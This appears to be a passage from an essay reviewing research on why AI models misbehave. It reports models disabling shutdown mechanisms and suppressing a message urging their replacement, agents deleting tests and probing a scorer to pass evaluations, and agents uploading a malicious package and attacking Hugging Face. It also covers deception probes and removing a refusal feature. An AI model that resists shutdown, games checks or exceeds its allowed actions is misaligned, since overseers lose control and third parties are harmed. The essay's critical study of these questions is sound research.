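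One of the investigators replied that they had not searched for such a combination. They had designed the changes for R1, whose reasoning they could read, and then applied them unchanged to o3. This is a good answer to the charge of searching, though the developer's note may still have had side effects. He conceded that the evidence about o3 was far from conclusive and regretted having stated the conclusion so strongly. When the critic produced further results from prompts that did not mention deployment, the investigator accepted that they answered one of his objections. Neither man had ruled out confusion or shown that it fully explained the decision.

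### Resisting shutdown

A similar dispute arose over models that interfered with a shutdown. For *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, which looked like a desire to survive.

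In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. We would expect this if the model had been unsure which instruction came first. A strong desire to survive should have kept it resisting.

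Their result does not settle the question for every model. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, including a statement that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, and this reduced resistance but did not always end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports large differences among thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt than in the user's message, which is odd because developers normally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

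Critics also doubted that the original instructions were so unclear. If a teacher tells a pupil to let anyone who comes for his pen take it, and the pupil hides the pen so he can finish his quiz, he can hardly claim the instruction was ambiguous. On this view, Gemini understood that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and acted on that reason until a more explicit order outweighed it. Nearly any goal gives an agent this kind of reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it values its own survival.

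One of Palisade's researchers said that he and Nanda agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment is good evidence against an overriding desire to survive in that setting, but it doesn't rule out a desire too weak to override a clear instruction. One critic suggested training a drive into the model instead of giving it a written task, so that rewording the prompt could not remove the conflict so easily.

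### Six hundred thousand runs

Case studies like these don't show whether a motive matters generally or only in one carefully built scenario. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared many possible influences at once. It gave 23 models opportunities for unsanctioned behaviour in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant that selected messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

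The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples. They called six of the factors strategic because these affected how far misbehaviour would serve a goal. The strategic factors included whether the humans' aims conflicted with the model's, whether anyone would review the model's actions and whether the misbehaviour would work. The non-strategic factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to consult humans.

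They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds of misbehaviour are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Giving a model an explicit goal, or creating a conflict of goals, multiplied these odds by roughly 1.5 on average. That would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%.

To compare the two groups of factors, let S be the improvement in a statistical model's predictions from adding the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone, and B the improvement from both. The strategic factors contribute S if they come first and B − N if they come second. The average of these, as a share of the total, is

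(S + B − N)/(2B)

For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 would give a strategic share of 110/200, or 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and overall the two groups had about equal influence. More capable models did not behave more or less strategically on this measure, though there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

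The even split partly reflects the choice of factors. Had the researchers replaced their instructions to consult humans with something as dull as the date, the strategic share would probably have been higher. The individual factors are more informative. Where a stated goal or a conflict of goals had a large effect, it changed behaviour in the expected direction 92% of the time. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is surprising if models misbehave for the sake of the result. (The scenarios often conveyed this more subtly than they conveyed the conflict, so some models may have missed it.)

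An effect in the expected direction can still have an innocent cause. In one scenario, a user asked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. A conflict of goals had a very strong effect on the models, which almost always complied without it but often asked the user for clarification when it was present. Asking counted as unsanctioned because time was short, though a careful human assistant might have done the same.

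The way the researchers obtained the misbehaviour could also have biased their results. Their first scenarios produced almost none, so they adjusted the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose they had adjusted only a version with a threat to the model, and then removed the threat. Misbehaviour would probably have fallen even if the threat was irrelevant, because they would have tuned every other detail to that version. They reduced this danger by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. However, the scenarios remained artificial, and some models' outputs described them as a possible test.

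UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly indicate genuine misalignment. The paper's more cautious reading fits the evidence better. It describes the observed behaviour as often open to other explanations and says the study did not produce an explicit account of any model's beliefs or aims.

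### How much a result can support

Much of the disagreement comes from moving too quickly from what a model did to why it did it. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim about misbehaviour. A behavioural claim might be that an agent deletes tests in 40% of runs under certain conditions. A functional claim might be that these deletions let bugs reach customers. A causal claim might be that the agent deletes tests because it aims for a clean test run. Establishing a causal claim requires experiments that rule out other explanations. Gupta and colleagues object that words such as "deception" and "self-preservation" suggest a causal claim even when a study supports only a behavioural one.

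Claims about a model's behaviour can also be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues scored the same model outputs repeatedly, varying only the language model that judged them and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also examined a deception benchmark whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. They found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether the model had deceived anyone.

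Some people reply that demanding strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic, and that tobacco companies used similar demands to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody calls it strong. This seems right, since the programmer can stop the agent from deleting tests while still investigating why it does so.

### Looking inside the network

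Sometimes experiments on the prompt rule out neither of two explanations. The programmer may suspect that the agent deletes tests when it believes the reviewer is away, and an engineer with access to the agent's neural network can look for that belief. The engineer collects passages implying that the reviewer is away and similar passages implying that the reviewer is present, records the network's activity for both, and looks for a pattern, called a feature, that distinguishes them. She may train a small classifier, called a probe, to find it.

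Finding the feature shows only that the network distinguishes the two situations. To test whether the feature affects the decision, the engineer suppresses it while the agent works and counts the deletions, then adds it when the reviewer is present and counts again. If deletions fall when she suppresses the feature and rise when she adds it, the feature probably influences them. She must also check that the agent can still repair bugs, because damaging the network might reduce deletions too. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study refusals. They found a pattern in several models, and removing it made the models comply with harmful requests but hardly changed their scores on general tests.

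This approach can help explain a well-known arithmetic mistake, in which some language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In 2024, Transluce examined this kind of mistake in a small Llama model and found activity in parts of the network associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September. Suppressing this activity made correct answers more likely. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, so the model seems to have ordered decimals in a way that makes sense for verses. People can understand this cause but would not easily have guessed it from the answer.

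Inspection can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on honest text that superficially resembled deception, such as sarcasm or a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms, apparently because they had learned to detect things that usually accompany deception. The pattern that best predicts a behaviour can also differ from the one that best changes it. If an engineer suppresses a promising feature and sees no effect, the feature may still be useful for predicting the behaviour without being a cause of it.

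Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a network's activity help to explain ordinary behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and a proposed edit to that model's prompt, and asked whether the edit would change what the model did. Opus did no better with any of the three tools tested than with the transcript alone. One tool described the network's activity in ordinary language. When an edit did change the behaviour, this tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. They usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but Opus had to guess that one led to the other.

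The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret. Such a secret stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The cause of an everyday mistake is usually in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so finding it in the network as well adds little. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to read an agent's reasons directly from its activity. But Karvonen and colleagues did not use the tools to alter the network, so their result is not evidence against experiments that do, like the one on refusals.

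They also looked at four oddities that another team had investigated with the language-based tool. In one, a model kept stating a wrong answer after its working had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer. Opus could guess all four causes from descriptions of the behaviour alone. That makes the tool less impressive as a source of ideas, though it may still help with checking them.

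Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect behaviour, using data about themselves and each other. Neither model had an advantage over the other in predicting its own behaviour. A coding agent trained this way might give useful predictions about its own deletions, but another model with the same evidence might do just as well.

### Motives in real incidents

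Real incidents are harder to investigate than staged ones. According to the companion post to the forensics study, investigators need the full transcript and a copy of the files to replay an incident, and even these may not be enough if the agent used outside services that have since changed. Investigators who cannot replay an incident may have to infer the agent's motive from what it did and wrote.

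Anthropic faced this problem after its models acted harmfully on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The incident that most concerned it involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Mythos repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic attributes the behavior to a tendency to disregard or misinterpret such evidence and to recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. If Mythos did hold the belief, it was epistemically irrational, but also convenient because it removed a reason to stop. Investigators could test whether the belief affected the decision by making the evidence impossible to miss and seeing whether the model still went ahead.

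METR investigated a more serious case in August 2026, after OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR described its investigation as brief, and its conclusion about motive is rightly tentative, because an agent might want to understand a scorer in order to cheat it or merely to learn what the task required. Researchers could test this conclusion by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and telling the agents at the start exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, most of them should then lose interest in the attack.
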